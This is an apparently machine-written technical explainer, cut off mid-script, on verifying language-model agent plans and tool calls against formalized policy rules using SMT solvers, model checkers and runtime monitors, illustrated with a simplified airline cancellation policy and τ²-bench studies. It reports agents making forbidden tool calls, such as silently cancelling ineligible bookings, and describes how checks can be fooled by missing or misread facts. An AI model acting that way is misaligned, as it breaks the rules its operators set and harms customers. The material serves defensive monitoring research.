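# Verifying language-model agent plans against formalized norms with solvers and model checkers

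## What a solver proves about a plan

Plan verification for language-model agents means checking an agent's plan against rules written in logic before the agent acts on it. For example, someone translates an airline's cancellation policy into formulas, a language model drafts a plan for a customer's request, and a separate program checks whether the plan could break any of the formulas. If it could, the model gets the plan back with the reason and tries again.

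The separate program is conventional software of a kind that engineers have long used to verify circuits and code. It reaches its verdict by logic, so the verdict is a proof about the formulas. But the airline cares about the policy, and most of the difficulty in the subject is in making the formulas match it.

A norm is a rule stating what an agent must, must not or may do. It can come from a law, a company policy or an ethical code. A formalized norm is a norm written in a logic that a program can evaluate.

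### Agents and their instructions

An agent is a language model plus software that treats some of the model's text as commands. Developers give the model a list of tools, which are named functions with arguments. When the model writes a tool call, such as one that cancels a booking, the software runs the function and passes the result back. The trace is the record of tool calls, arguments and results in one execution. A plan is the sequence of actions the agent intends to take, possibly with branches and loops.

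Norms usually reach the agent as prose. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of customer-service agents in which the model's prompt is a few lines of general instruction followed by the whole policy document. The airline policy includes a warning that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent must make sure they apply before it calls the tool.

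Agents do not always check that a call is allowed before making it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes such tools as policy-permissive, meaning that they execute any well-formed call, whether or not it is allowed. The tool raises no error, the booking is gone, and the agent may report success. With gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive and now old model, 78% of the failures on the airline tasks were silent in this way. The model succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts but succeeded five times out of five on only 8% of tasks, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

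Better models still attempt calls that break the rules. Reddy and colleagues used four simple checks to screen gpt-5.2's calls, and the checks blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 trials. The true number of violations is probably lower, because on the smaller model one of the four checks was right only 5% of the times it fired. Still, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same airline policy with a different set of checks, which refused 33 calls, including 14 cancellations of ineligible bookings.

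### A simplified airline

Take an airline with just three norms, far fewer than any real one:

- N1: never cancel a booking with a flown segment.
- N2: cancel only if the booking is at most 24 hours old or business class.
- N3: after cancelling, send a confirmation before finishing.

Booking A is a 30-hour-old economy booking, and its owner wants to cancel it. N1 does not forbid the cancellation, because nobody has flown any part of the trip, but N2 does.

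N1 and N2 are simplified from the airline policy that Barres and colleagues used. The full policy also permits cancellation when the airline has cancelled the flight, or when the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. An insured customer who had fallen ill could therefore cancel booking A under the full policy. N3 has no counterpart in that policy. It constrains what happens after an action, whereas N1 and N2 constrain the action itself, so it requires different methods.

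### The checking programs

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether logical constraints over numbers, strings and other data can all be true together. To test the cancellation of booking A against N2, one gives the solver four lines:

```
cancel → (age ≤ 24 or cabin = business)
age = 30
cabin = economy
cancel
```

The four lines cannot all be true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the cancellation breaks the norm. Many solvers can also return an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. Here the core is all four lines, because dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. If the input also contained N1 and the fact that booking A is unflown, a minimal core would omit both. The core is a decent explanation because it includes the age, the cabin and N2 but nothing irrelevant.

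N3 is awkward to express this way because it concerns a sequence of events. A model checker tests whether every possible run of a finite-state model satisfies a property. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard kind of model, a Kripke structure. It has a finite set of states, some marked as starting points, and a list of permitted moves between them. Each state is labeled with the facts that hold there.

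The property itself is a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In the variant called LTL, where G means "always" and F means "eventually", the core of N3 is

G (cancelled → F confirmed)

Suppose a plan looks up a booking, cancels it and sends the confirmation, but if the mail tool fails, it finishes without doing anything else. A test run with working mail would look fine. The model checker also explores the branch where mail fails and returns a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property. In this run, the plan looks up the booking, cancels it, fails to send the mail and finishes.

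LTL formulas describe single runs. CTL, the other common variant, describes the tree of possible futures, so each of its temporal operators is preceded by A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path"). In CTL, N3 becomes AG (cancelled → AF confirmed). CTL can also express requirements that LTL cannot, for example that a handover to a human remains possible from every state the agent can reach.

N1 and N2 are safety properties, requirements that something bad never happens. A finite trace can show that one is broken, since a single forbidden cancellation is enough. "Eventually send a confirmation" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, and no unfinished trace can show that it is broken because the email might still come. N3 requires the confirmation "before finishing", so a trace that reaches the end without one breaks the norm. An agent that cancels and then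 runs forever without sending the email breaks only the liveness part. A runtime monitor, a component that checks each tool call just before execution and can block it, has only the trace so far to check, so it can stop the agent from finishing too early but cannot make it send the email. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats plans as finite sequences, so "eventually" means "before the end".

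Answer set programming suits norms that come as a rule with exceptions. It is a form of logic programming with default rules, solved by searching for consistent sets of conclusions. N2 could look like this:

```
refuse(B)   :- booking(B), not eligible(B).
eligible(B) :- recent(B).
eligible(B) :- business(B).
```

The sign `:-` reads as "if", and `not eligible(B)` holds whenever the program cannot derive that B is eligible. Given only the fact that A is a booking, the program derives that the agent should refuse. If the fact that A is business class is added, the program no longer derives this. In the classical logic of an SMT solver, adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

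The logic program and the SMT solver also handle missing information differently. If the age of booking A is missing, the logic program rejects the cancellation. An SMT solver asked only whether the cancellation is compatible with N2 can assign the booking an age of ten hours and return "satisfiable". A careful designer either supplies every fact the norm mentions or asks the solver instead whether a violation is possible.

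### Draft, check, redraft

These pieces form a loop. The language model drafts a plan or a single action, software translates the draft into a formal model, and a checker tests that formal model against the formalized norms. The agent executes the draft if it passes. Otherwise, the language model receives the reason for the failure and drafts again.

For booking A, a first draft of the plan might look up A, cancel it, and finish. This draft violates N2, because A is an economy booking made 30 hours ago, and N3, because no run of the plan sends a confirmation. A sensible second draft looks up A, explains to the customer why the airline will not cancel, and finishes. N3 no longer applies because the agent cancels nothing.

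Translating a plan into a formal model deserves more attention than it gets. *CaMeLoT* (2026) has the language model write its plan as a Python program, from which ordinary software extracts the syntax tree and builds the state model for nuXmv, a model checker. When the check fails, the system explains the counterexample in plain language and prompts the language model to repair the plan. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) have the language model draft its plan in a small planning language designed for verification, so little translation remains. Ramani and colleagues instead have the language model write the formal model. On a set of planning problems, GPT-5 judged the validity of plans with 99.6% accuracy when asked directly, but accuracy was 95.9% when it translated the plans for a model checker, even excluding the roughly 7% of cases in which the output was unusable. Some of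 the translated models passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

A system that asks an agent to replan after each rejection needs a limit on the number of attempts. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, intercept each tool call, test it with the SMT solver Z3, and send the unsat core back to the model after a rejection. The agent can replan up to three times before control returns to the user. He et al. also cap the number of repairs, but when the cap is reached, their system proceeds with the best partly verified plan and relies on a runtime monitor to block whatever the check missed.

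Those two designs check at different moments, which changes what they have to check. Just before a cancellation, the agent can already have looked up the booking, so the checker deals with one booking and known facts. A plan drafted at the start of the conversation has to cover bookings of any age and cabin, so it needs branches. An example from He and colleagues is close to N1 and N2. Their plan looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking, cancels if the answer is 24 or less, and declines otherwise. The plan omits another check the policy requires, that no flight has been flown. For most customers the omission would do no harm, but the verifier rejects the plan before any tool runs because some possible run breaks the policy. A further option, constrained decoding, moves the check earlier still by restricting what the model can generate to permitted actions.

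Most of this predates language models. Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs in 1977, and in 2000 Fausto Giunchiglia and Paolo Traverso published *Planning as Model Checking*, which treated planning as a model-checking problem. Researchers began combining these methods with language models in 2023 and 2024. Lemur, first posted in October 2023, combined a language model with automated program verification. In a 2024 paper whose title began "LLMs Can't Plan", Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued for LLM-Modulo frameworks, in which a language model proposes plans and external verifiers check them for faults. The title's judgement was about the models of early 2024, and the case for an external verifier no longer depends on it.

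### The guarantee and its conditions

Call the formalized norms N, the model of the tools M, the facts supplied F and the plan P. A successful check of the whole plan proves this:

every run of P that is consistent with M and F satisfies N.

A solver's proof shows that the checked plan complies if the formalized norms, the model of the tools and the facts are right. The agent's conduct complies only if the agent also carries out the plan it submitted. Any of these conditions can fail even when the proof is valid.

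The facts given to the solver can be wrong. If the lookup tool reports a booking's age in whole days and rounds down, booking A is recorded as one day old, and conversion code turns that into 24 hours. The solver then finds N2 satisfied, and the agent cancels a booking it should have kept. In the system that Winston and colleagues built, a language model extracts the facts from the conversation and the tool arguments, so anything the model misreads becomes a premise of the proof.

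The model of the tools is a set of assumptions about what each tool does. If the mail tool returns "sent" when it has only queued the message, a proof that the plan satisfies N3 rests on a false assumption. He et al. write these assumptions as contracts, with a precondition on each tool's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. After every call, their monitor compares the actual result with the postcondition and aborts the run if they don't match, because a broken contract undermines whatever the verifier proved with it. The monitor also handles agents that stray from the plan, which can happen because the executor is itself a language model and by default treats the verified plan as guidance.

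The formalized norms can also be wrong. N2 as written above omits the insurance exception in the fuller airline policy, and a solver will enforce it anyway. Such mistakes are common in practice, and checking plans against the formula will not reveal them.

Compliance is also a low bar on its own. An agent that does nothing at all satisfies N1, N2 and N3. Researchers therefore report two numbers. Conformance is the share of tasks whose trace breaks none of the formalized norms. Safe success is stricter, and Dantas and colleagues define its rate as

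safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no norm broken) / (all tasks).

Refusing to cancel booking A counts towards both. Refusing to cancel an unflown booking made ten hours ago counts towards conformance only.

### The airline and retail tests

Much of the evidence on whether the loop works comes from one family of tests. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 with airline and retail domains. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, revised both and added a telecoms domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone.

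In each task, a second language model plays the customer. Its private brief covers who the customer is, what they want and what they will settle for, and the model reveals these details gradually. The agent has the policy document and a set of tools. Barres and colleagues report 50 tasks, 2,000 reservations and twelve tools for the airline domain, and 115 tasks, 1,000 orders and thirteen tools for retail. Six of the airline tools and seven of the retail tools change the database.

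Scoring for both depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state, but also on whether the agent told the customer what it needed to. The main metric is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, the usual estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the fraction of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt at every task has a pass^1 of 80% but a pass^4 of about 41%.

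None of this measures conformance directly. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before making it, but an agent that skips the question and makes the right change leaves the same database as one that asks. Reddy and colleagues point out that the retail tools enforce their own preconditions, so a forbidden cancellation there produces an error, and an external check has much less to catch than in the airline domain.

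The tests also have faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of a public leaderboard, lists 24 of the original 50 airline tasks as having known problems in grading or specification. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26 and describes the problems with the rest. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent whose solver correctly blocks the cancellation fails the task. Barres and colleagues also found errors by the simulated customer in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 13 of them serious enough to make the task impossible.

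Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecoms tasks, so scores depend on the edition used as well as, heavily, on the model. In 2025, GPT-4.1 passed 56% of airline tasks and 74% of retail tasks on a single attempt. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a 2026 post about a harder banking test, reports that frontier models routinely score above 80% on the older domains. Winston and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the agent in their solver experiment, which left a checker many more errors to catch than a frontier model would.

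## Choosing and writing the norms to be checked

A policy document mixes rules with background facts, advice on tone and appeals to good sense, and only some of this can be expressed in logic. The first step is to split the text into single requirements. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, have a language model break up the airline policy, especially where an "or" joins two conditions, and link each piece to the tool it governs. The model sets aside any piece that no program could test before the tool is called and explains why to a human expert. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also numbers the requirements, so a reviewer can find any that lack a formal rule, as well as any formal rule that matches no requirement.

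### Testable and untestable norms

A program can test a requirement if the requirement's words have definite meanings and the program can read the relevant facts. N1 meets both conditions because a booking record shows which segments the passenger has flown. A program can't test "Refuse unsafe requests" until someone defines "unsafe".

Benchmarks for agents often leave norms unstated or their key words undefined. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the security and safety of tool-using agents. They searched preprints from January 2022 to March 2026, used a language model to discard papers that proposed no benchmark, and inspected the remaining 301 by hand. Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 (61%) give the agent no security or safety requirements. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is supposed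 to refuse to forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 (24%) state only goals, such as declining to reveal "private" information, without defining the key word.

Seven of the benchmarks (9%) state rules that a program could verify, 85% state no such rules, and five were too unclear to classify. In five of the seven, the rules apply across all tasks, and all five test agents with a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings. A narrow job has few tools, so someone can list the rules in advance. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents have no such rules.

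Hong and colleagues considered writing the missing rules themselves but found that the existing answer keys conflicted. For example, in one task from a benchmark of business tasks, the agent must refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but in another it must answer an almost identical question. The 85% figure describes researchers' habits, and company policies may be more explicit.

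For their second study, Hong and colleagues asked which verifiable requirements conventional code could enforce. They used the airline policy from τ²-bench, the policy from CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants, and a new policy for MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for medical records. MedAgentBench had no policy of its own, so language models wrote one. Many sentences merely gave information or described things outside the agent's control. Without them, 126 requirements remained, and the researchers judged that code could enforce 93, or 74%:

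| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench (written by models) | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Simple mechanisms were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements (95%). Most of these needed a check of a tool call's arguments against the database, and the rest needed fixed formats for tool calls, confirmation steps written in code, or message templates. The other five requirements needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which follows where data came from and where it may go. All five were in the medical policy, so the two policies written by people needed neither technique.

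The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups. The first covers persona and tone, and the second forbids invented information. The third prescribes how a conversation should proceed, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The fourth depends on common sense. For example, the airline policy tells agents not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking.

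*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the same airline policy. It splits the policy into 43 requirements and finds that a checker that sees only a call's arguments could test 14 of them. These 14 include none of the five cancellation rules, among which are the originals of N1 and N2. A cancellation call contains a booking number, but the booking's age and cabin are in the database.

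Most of this disagreement is about what the checker may read. In Kang and colleagues' catalogue, ten more requirements need only a database lookup, which brings the total to 24 of 43. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation. Hong and colleagues count some such requirements as enforceable because code can request confirmation directly from the customer without interpreting the chat. *PROBE* (2026), which uses a different flight-booking simulation, checks 16 of 20 policies with code. During training, it uses a hybrid check that includes a language model for four policies: whether the agent mentioned premium options, suggested a round trip, got explicit confirmation, and kept internal pricing confidential.

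Rewriting can make an untestable norm testable, but it can have drawbacks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can apply that rule, but it would block compensation for a customer who asks for "some money back". *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) replaces "the customer agreed" with a record from a confirmation screen, which is valid once and only for the exact action shown. In the paper's airline, retail and telecoms experiments, a language model simulated the screen, so its mistakes could have given the checker false evidence of consent.

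Norms that are hard to formalize stay in the prompt or go to a second language model that reviews the agent's work. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests, and recommends hard enforcement wherever the policy is precise enough. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car agents that makes this choice rule by rule. The system tries to turn a norm such as "close any window open more than 20% when the air conditioning goes on" into a lookup, a threshold and a required tool call. If it cannot validate the arguments of that call, the system treats the norm as advice.

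### Violations and task success

The third study by Hong and colleagues measured what happens when code enforces the enforceable requirements. They ran the three benchmarks with and without blocking checks around the tools, and kept the full policy in the prompt in both conditions. In the runs without blocking, the same checks only recorded violations.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
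|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, hostile users (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, violations necessarily fell to zero in every row, because the checks block exactly what the study counts. The success rates are more informative. They never fell, despite the common worry that checks hinder agents. The gains were statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench (p < 0.01) but not in the airline domain, where GPT-4o's 12-point gain amounts to six tasks.

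The medical gain also depends on which tools the agents without checks have. MedAgentBench originally gave agents two generic web-request tools, which Hong and colleagues replaced with eight specific ones before adding checks. Agents with the generic tools succeeded on 64% of tasks, not significantly below the 67% with checks, but they broke rules in 39% of runs, and in 78% when users were hostile. Replacing the tools therefore prevented many violations even without checks.

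The violation rates are a little uncertain. Some checks need an extra argument, such as a user ID to compare with the booking's owner. The researchers paused the run at such calls, asked the model to repeat the call with the extra argument, and resumed from the original call. They counted a run as unsafe if the model could not supply the argument, even though the call might have been allowed. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, another 10% of runs stayed unclassified because the model did not reproduce its call.

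Based on the traces, Hong and colleagues suggest that success rose because a blocked call returns an error naming the broken requirement, so the agent can try something else.

### Ordinary code or a solver

For a single cancellation with known facts, N1 and N2 fit in a few lines of Python:

```
def may_cancel(b):
    return (not b.flown
            and (b.age_hours <= 24 or b.cabin == "business"))
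```

A solver would return the same verdict more slowly. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) stores each rule as a short record that names the tools it applies to, a ready-made test, and the policy sentence behind it, and its checker decides in microseconds without a solver. Given this and the 95% figure, a team should start with ordinary code and add a solver for questions that code handles badly. Those questions tend to involve several rules or several steps, whereas Hong and colleagues considered requirements one at a time, at the moment of the call.

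Rules that are harmless alone can block each other. Suppose an airline lets agents look up a booking only after verifying the customer's identity, and lets them verify identity only against a booking they have looked up. Together, these rules leave the agent with no legal first step. Yu and colleagues check each rule for deadlock separately and report that a file with two mutually blocking rules loads without an error or warning. A short search through the rules would find a loop this simple. Once the conditions also involve amounts, dates and fare classes, it is easier to use a solver to check whether any sequence of calls reaches a cancellation.

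To do that, one gives the solver a separate copy of each variable for each step, a technique called unrolling. If the agent calls a tool at step 1, the tool's preconditions must hold at step 1 and its effects at step 2. For a plan of three steps that cancels first, N3 becomes

cancel₁ → (confirm₂ ∨ confirm₃)

*MANTRA* (2026) uses unrolling to compare two formal descriptions of the same workflow. One specifies when each tool is available and what it changes, and the other lists compliance checks, for example that an agent must check inventory before assigning a warehouse worker. The solver Z3 searches for a sequence of tool calls, up to a fixed length, on which the two descriptions disagree. Ordinary tests would find only the disagreements that somebody thought to test for.

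Missing facts are the other case. Suppose the age of an unflown business-class booking is missing. N2 permits the cancellation at any age. The Python function above crashes when it compares the missing age with 24, but it would have returned "true" if the cabin test came first. Sankar and colleagues' checker treats missing data as an error and denies the call. A solver can check whether any possible age would break N2. For this booking none would, so the call can go ahead. For an economy booking, the solver can find an age that would, such as 25 hours, which shows the agent what to look up. Often the agent could have looked up the booking first, and then ordinary code would be enough.

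### Four encoding patterns

Most norms fit a small number of templates. In a 1999 study, Dwyer and colleagues collected about 500 temporal requirements from people who verify software and sorted them into patterns. These include absence (something never happens), response (one thing always follows another) and precedence (one thing always comes before another). Later papers give different figures for the share of requirements that fit, with over 90% in *Events in Linear-Time Properties* and 80% in *A Verified Approach for Checking Real-Time Specification Patterns* (2013).

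The verb in a policy sentence is a poor guide to the right template. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) extracted 443 rules from the Asian Institute of Technology's policies: 308 obligations, 75 permissions and 60 prohibitions. They had first labeled 12 more as permissions because of the word "may". On review, they found that ten of those were obligations and two, which said "may not", were prohibitions. In leases, "the tenant shall be entitled to" grants a permission, although "shall" usually signals a duty.

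In the formulas below, cancel(b) is true at the step where the agent calls the cancellation tool on booking b. The terms confirm(b) and lookup(b) work the same way, and finish is true when the agent ends the task. Each formula applies to every booking b.

**A prohibition.** N1 is

G ¬(cancel(b) ∧ flown(b))

The formula for checking a single call omits the G. It doesn't specify what the program does when it lacks information on whether anyone has flown. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks a call while a condition is known to hold, from a precondition, which blocks the call until a condition is known to hold. When the flight status is missing, the program allows the cancellation if N1 is a prohibition on cancelling flown bookings, but blocks it if N1 is a precondition that the booking be unflown. A precondition is safer for irreversible actions.

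**A conditional permission meant exclusively.** Policies often say that customers may cancel within 24 hours or in business class, and leave readers to infer that nobody else may. The literal translation is

(age ≤ 24 ∨ cabin = business) → allowed

For booking A the left side is false, so the formula says nothing about it. The solver is free to make "allowed" true. Winston and colleagues ran into exactly this. An automated reasoning tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines of constraints for the airline policy, including a cancellation rule that worked in one direction only, and the solver let forbidden cancellations through. The repair is to use "if and only if", and to tie the action to the permission:

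allowed ↔ (age ≤ 24 ∨ cabin = business)
cancel → allowed

Together these imply N2 as stated in the previous section. All the grounds for permission have to go into one formula. Translating "customers may cancel within 24 hours" and "business customers may cancel" as separate "only if" formulas permits only cancellations that meet both conditions.

**An obligation with a deadline.** The formula given earlier for the core of N3 left out "before finishing". The operator U, "until", supplies it: p U q means that q eventually happens and that p holds at every step before then. N3 is

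G (cancel(b) → (¬finish U confirm(b)))

The b matters. Without it, an agent could cancel two bookings, send one confirmation and pass, because a confirmation does follow each cancellation.

A deadline can also be a time limit. A norm that requires confirmation within 30 minutes of cancelling becomes G (cancel(b) → F≤30 confirm(b)), where F≤30 means "at some point in the next 30 minutes". *A Verified Approach for Checking Real-Time Specification Patterns* extends Dwyer's response pattern with time limits of this kind. The limit makes the obligation a safety property, since a trace that reaches minute 31 after the cancellation without a confirmation has violated the norm.

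For a runtime monitor, N3 becomes a condition on finishing:

finish → (b never cancelled, or no cancellation of b since a confirmation for b)

This works because the software can intercept the agent's attempt to finish. Checks that run only before tool calls miss required actions that the agent never attempts. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss an agent that chooses not to cancel a booking when the policy says it should.

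**An ordering rule.** N1 and N2 depend on facts from the booking record, so the agent should look up a booking before cancelling it:

¬cancel(b) W lookup(b)

W ("weak until") works like U except that the second event need never happen, so an agent that neither looks up nor cancels complies. A monitor can check the equivalent rule that each cancellation of b requires an earlier lookup of b. Sankar and colleagues write rules of this kind with the past-time operators "previous", "once" and "since", and can limit each operator to a single booking or order and to a time window. A window would be useful here, because a passenger may have flown since an old lookup.

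LTL also has a "next" operator, but ordering rules that use it are fragile. *Events in Property Patterns* warns that an extra step in which nothing changes can alter the truth of a formula that uses the operator. For example, if a rule required confirmation to be the next step after a cancellation, an agent that checked the customer's email address in between would violate it.

### Hard constraints and violation flags

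People and agents sometimes break norms. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, allows for this by putting an operator in front of a statement. O(¬cancel) means that the agent ought not to cancel, and it can be true even if the agent cancels. The formulas above are hard constraints with no such operator, so ¬(cancel ∧ flown) is true only if nobody cancels a flown booking.

That works for checking an action beforehand but works badly once someone has broken the norm. Suppose a clerk mistakenly cancelled a flown booking yesterday, and the agent is now handling the complaint. If the solver receives that fact along with N1, its input is contradictory before the agent proposes anything, so it will reject every call, even an email of apology. A system that instead requires a proof of compliance, and has N1 among its assumptions, will approve every call, because anything follows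 from a contradiction.

Hard constraints also treat any action that isn't prohibited as permitted. N1, N2 and N3 don't refer to the person making the request, so a solver with only these norms would let a stranger cancel someone else's business-class booking. It can't distinguish actions the airline deliberately allowed from actions nobody considered.

Sankar and colleagues avoid this by requiring explicit permission. Their checker allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable prohibition does, and all of these rules evaluate without error. It denies calls that no permit covers by default, but how much this blocks depends on how narrowly the permits are written. For each τ²-bench domain, they wrote a single permit covering all of the agent's tools. The default therefore only stopped agents from using tools that were not theirs, mostly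 the telecoms customer's phone controls, and left everything else to the requirements.

The alternative to a hard constraint is a violation flag, a variable that records whether someone has broken a norm:

v1 ↔ (cancel ∧ flown)

This formula allows a forbidden cancellation but makes v1 true when one occurs. Adding ¬v1 to the solver's input restores the hard constraint. Without ¬v1, the system can log the violation, count it, or attach a consequence to it, such as a duty to remedy it. The formula has to be a biconditional. If v1 only implied a forbidden cancellation, the solver could set v1 to false even when one occurred, so adding ¬v1 would not rule the cancellation out.

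The recording mode that Hong and colleagues used amounts to a set of violation flags that are not required to be false. Kaewsawee and colleagues also report violations without blocking anything. They translate rules into SHACL, a language for validating databases. A record that breaks a rule stays in the database and appears in a report with a severity level. Obligations and prohibitions produce violations, while permissions produce notes marked as information, so an express permission remains visible.

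One system can use both approaches. The airline might require v1 and v2, the flags for N1 and N2, to be false before any cancellation, since a wrongful cancellation is hard to undo. It might only log the flag for N3, because an agent under a hard version of N3 could never finish if the mail tool failed just after a cancellation.

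## Checking one action with an SMT solver

The simplest job for a solver is to judge one tool call when the agent attempts it. By that point, the conversation usually contains the facts that the norms depend on. A checker has to pass those facts to the solver and then run a suitable query. Winston and colleagues published a checker of this kind in March 2026.

### From tool call to verdict

Before any customer arrives, Winston and colleagues translate the policy into constraints on the tools' arguments and on the state the agent can observe. A language model drafts the translation under human guidance, and they compared four ways of organizing this process. They write the constraints in the standard input language for SMT solvers, which SMT-LIB (2026) defines.

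When the agent proposes a call, the framework takes these steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It consults a schema that lists the variables the policy needs for this tool. For a cancellation under N1 and N2, these would be the booking's age, its cabin, and whether anyone has flown a segment.
3. It has a language model read the conversation and extract a value for each variable.
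4. It adds the values and the proposed call to the policy as further constraints.
5. It asks the solver Z3 whether all the constraints can be true together.
6. If Z3 answers "satisfiable", the tool runs. If Z3 answers "unsatisfiable", the framework blocks the call and sends the agent the unsat core.

Extraction is the only step here that depends on a language model's judgment. It is harder than it looks, because the record of booking A would normally contain the time of booking, not an age in hours, so the model has to find the current time and subtract. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a commercial service that checks chatbot answers against company rules and has a similar extraction step. The document advises customers to avoid policies that require the model to compute or interpret a value. In the airline example, ordinary code should do the subtraction instead of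 the model.

AWS also calls the written description of each variable the most important factor in extracting values accurately. "How old the booking is" would be a poor description of the age variable, because a model could answer in days. "Hours since the time of booking, rounded up" is better because it specifies both the unit and the rounding. If the model rounded down, a booking made 24 hours and 20 minutes ago would wrongly satisfy N2. The AWS service also has several models translate the same text independently and reports the share that agree. This should expose an error made by one model, but not an error they all make.

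The designer must also decide whose statements count as facts. An agent may write "the customer has confirmed" when the customer has not, and a model that reads the whole conversation could accept the claim as true. Yu and colleagues, whose checker uses no solver, accept facts only from tool results and the customer's messages. Customers can also be wrong about some facts, such as when they booked. A cautious designer would take the booking's age and cabin directly from the booking record and use the language model only for facts that the record lacks and the conversation contains, such as the reason for cancelling.

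### Booking A as solver input

Here is the check on booking A, the unflown economy booking made 30 hours ago. In SMT-LIB, an operator comes before its arguments, so `(<= age 24)` means the age is at most 24. The operator `=>` means "implies".

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-datatypes ((Cabin 0)) (((economy) (business))))
(declare-const age Int)
(declare-const cabin Cabin)
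(declare-const flown Bool)
(declare-const cancel Bool)

; the norms
(assert (! (=> cancel (not flown)) :named N1))
(assert (! (=> cancel (or (<= age 24) (= cabin business)))
           :named N2))

; the facts and the proposed call
(assert (= age 30))
(assert (= cabin economy))
(assert (not flown))
(assert cancel)

(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The solver prints:

```
unsat
(N2)
```

The first line means that no assignment of values makes all six assertions true, so the framework blocks the call. The second line is the unsat core. It contains only N2 because the script uses `:named` to label only the two norms. Under the SMT-LIB standard, a core lists only labeled assertions, which are unsatisfiable together with the unlabeled ones. Labeling the facts as well would add the age, the cabin and the call to the core.

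The short core is convenient for logging which norm blocked a call. The long core is more useful to an agent that has to explain the refusal to a customer, and it is safer when the facts may be faulty. If the extraction produced two ages for the booking, 30 and 10, the unlabeled assertions would contradict each other even without the norms, and the solver could return an empty core, which would indicate an error in the facts.

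A core may also omit some of the norms a call would break. If someone had flown the first segment of booking A, the cancellation would break both N1 and N2, but either norm is enough for a contradiction, so the solver may return just one. A core may also include unnecessary members. According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for another SMT solver, cvc5, solvers try to keep cores small but do not guarantee that they contain only what is needed. An airline that wants to find every broken norm can test each one separately, which takes little computation for a handful of norms.

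### Can the call comply, or must it?

Winston and colleagues' framework checks whether the call can be compliant, given the facts in the input. This is the right check when the input includes every relevant fact. If one is missing, the solver may assign it any value, including one that makes the call compliant.

Suppose a booking is 30 hours old and unflown, but the extraction did not find its cabin. Deleting the line `(assert (= cabin economy))` from the script reproduces this situation. The solver then returns "sat", because the booking would satisfy N2 if it were business class. The framework therefore runs the cancellation, which violates the airline's policy if the cabin was economy.

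The stricter question is whether the known facts entail compliance, meaning that the call is compliant whatever the missing facts turn out to be. Solvers have no separate command for entailment, so one asserts the negation of compliance together with the known facts and checks whether the result is satisfiable. If the solver returns "unsat", the call must be compliant. If it returns "sat", the values it found are a counterexample, as course slides from the University of Rochester put it.

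The script below uses the violation flags from the previous section. Flag v1 is true when the agent cancels a flown booking, and v2 is true when it cancels an old booking outside business class. The script keeps the earlier declarations, drops the two asserted norms, and turns on the option that lets the solver report values.

```
(define-fun v1 () Bool (and cancel flown))
(define-fun v2 () Bool
  (and cancel (> age 24) (not (= cabin business))))

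(assert (= age 30))
(assert (not flown))
(assert cancel)

(push 1)
(assert (not (or v1 v2)))  ; can the call comply?
(check-sat)                ; sat
(pop 1)                    ; withdraw that assertion

(assert (or v1 v2))        ; can the call break a norm?
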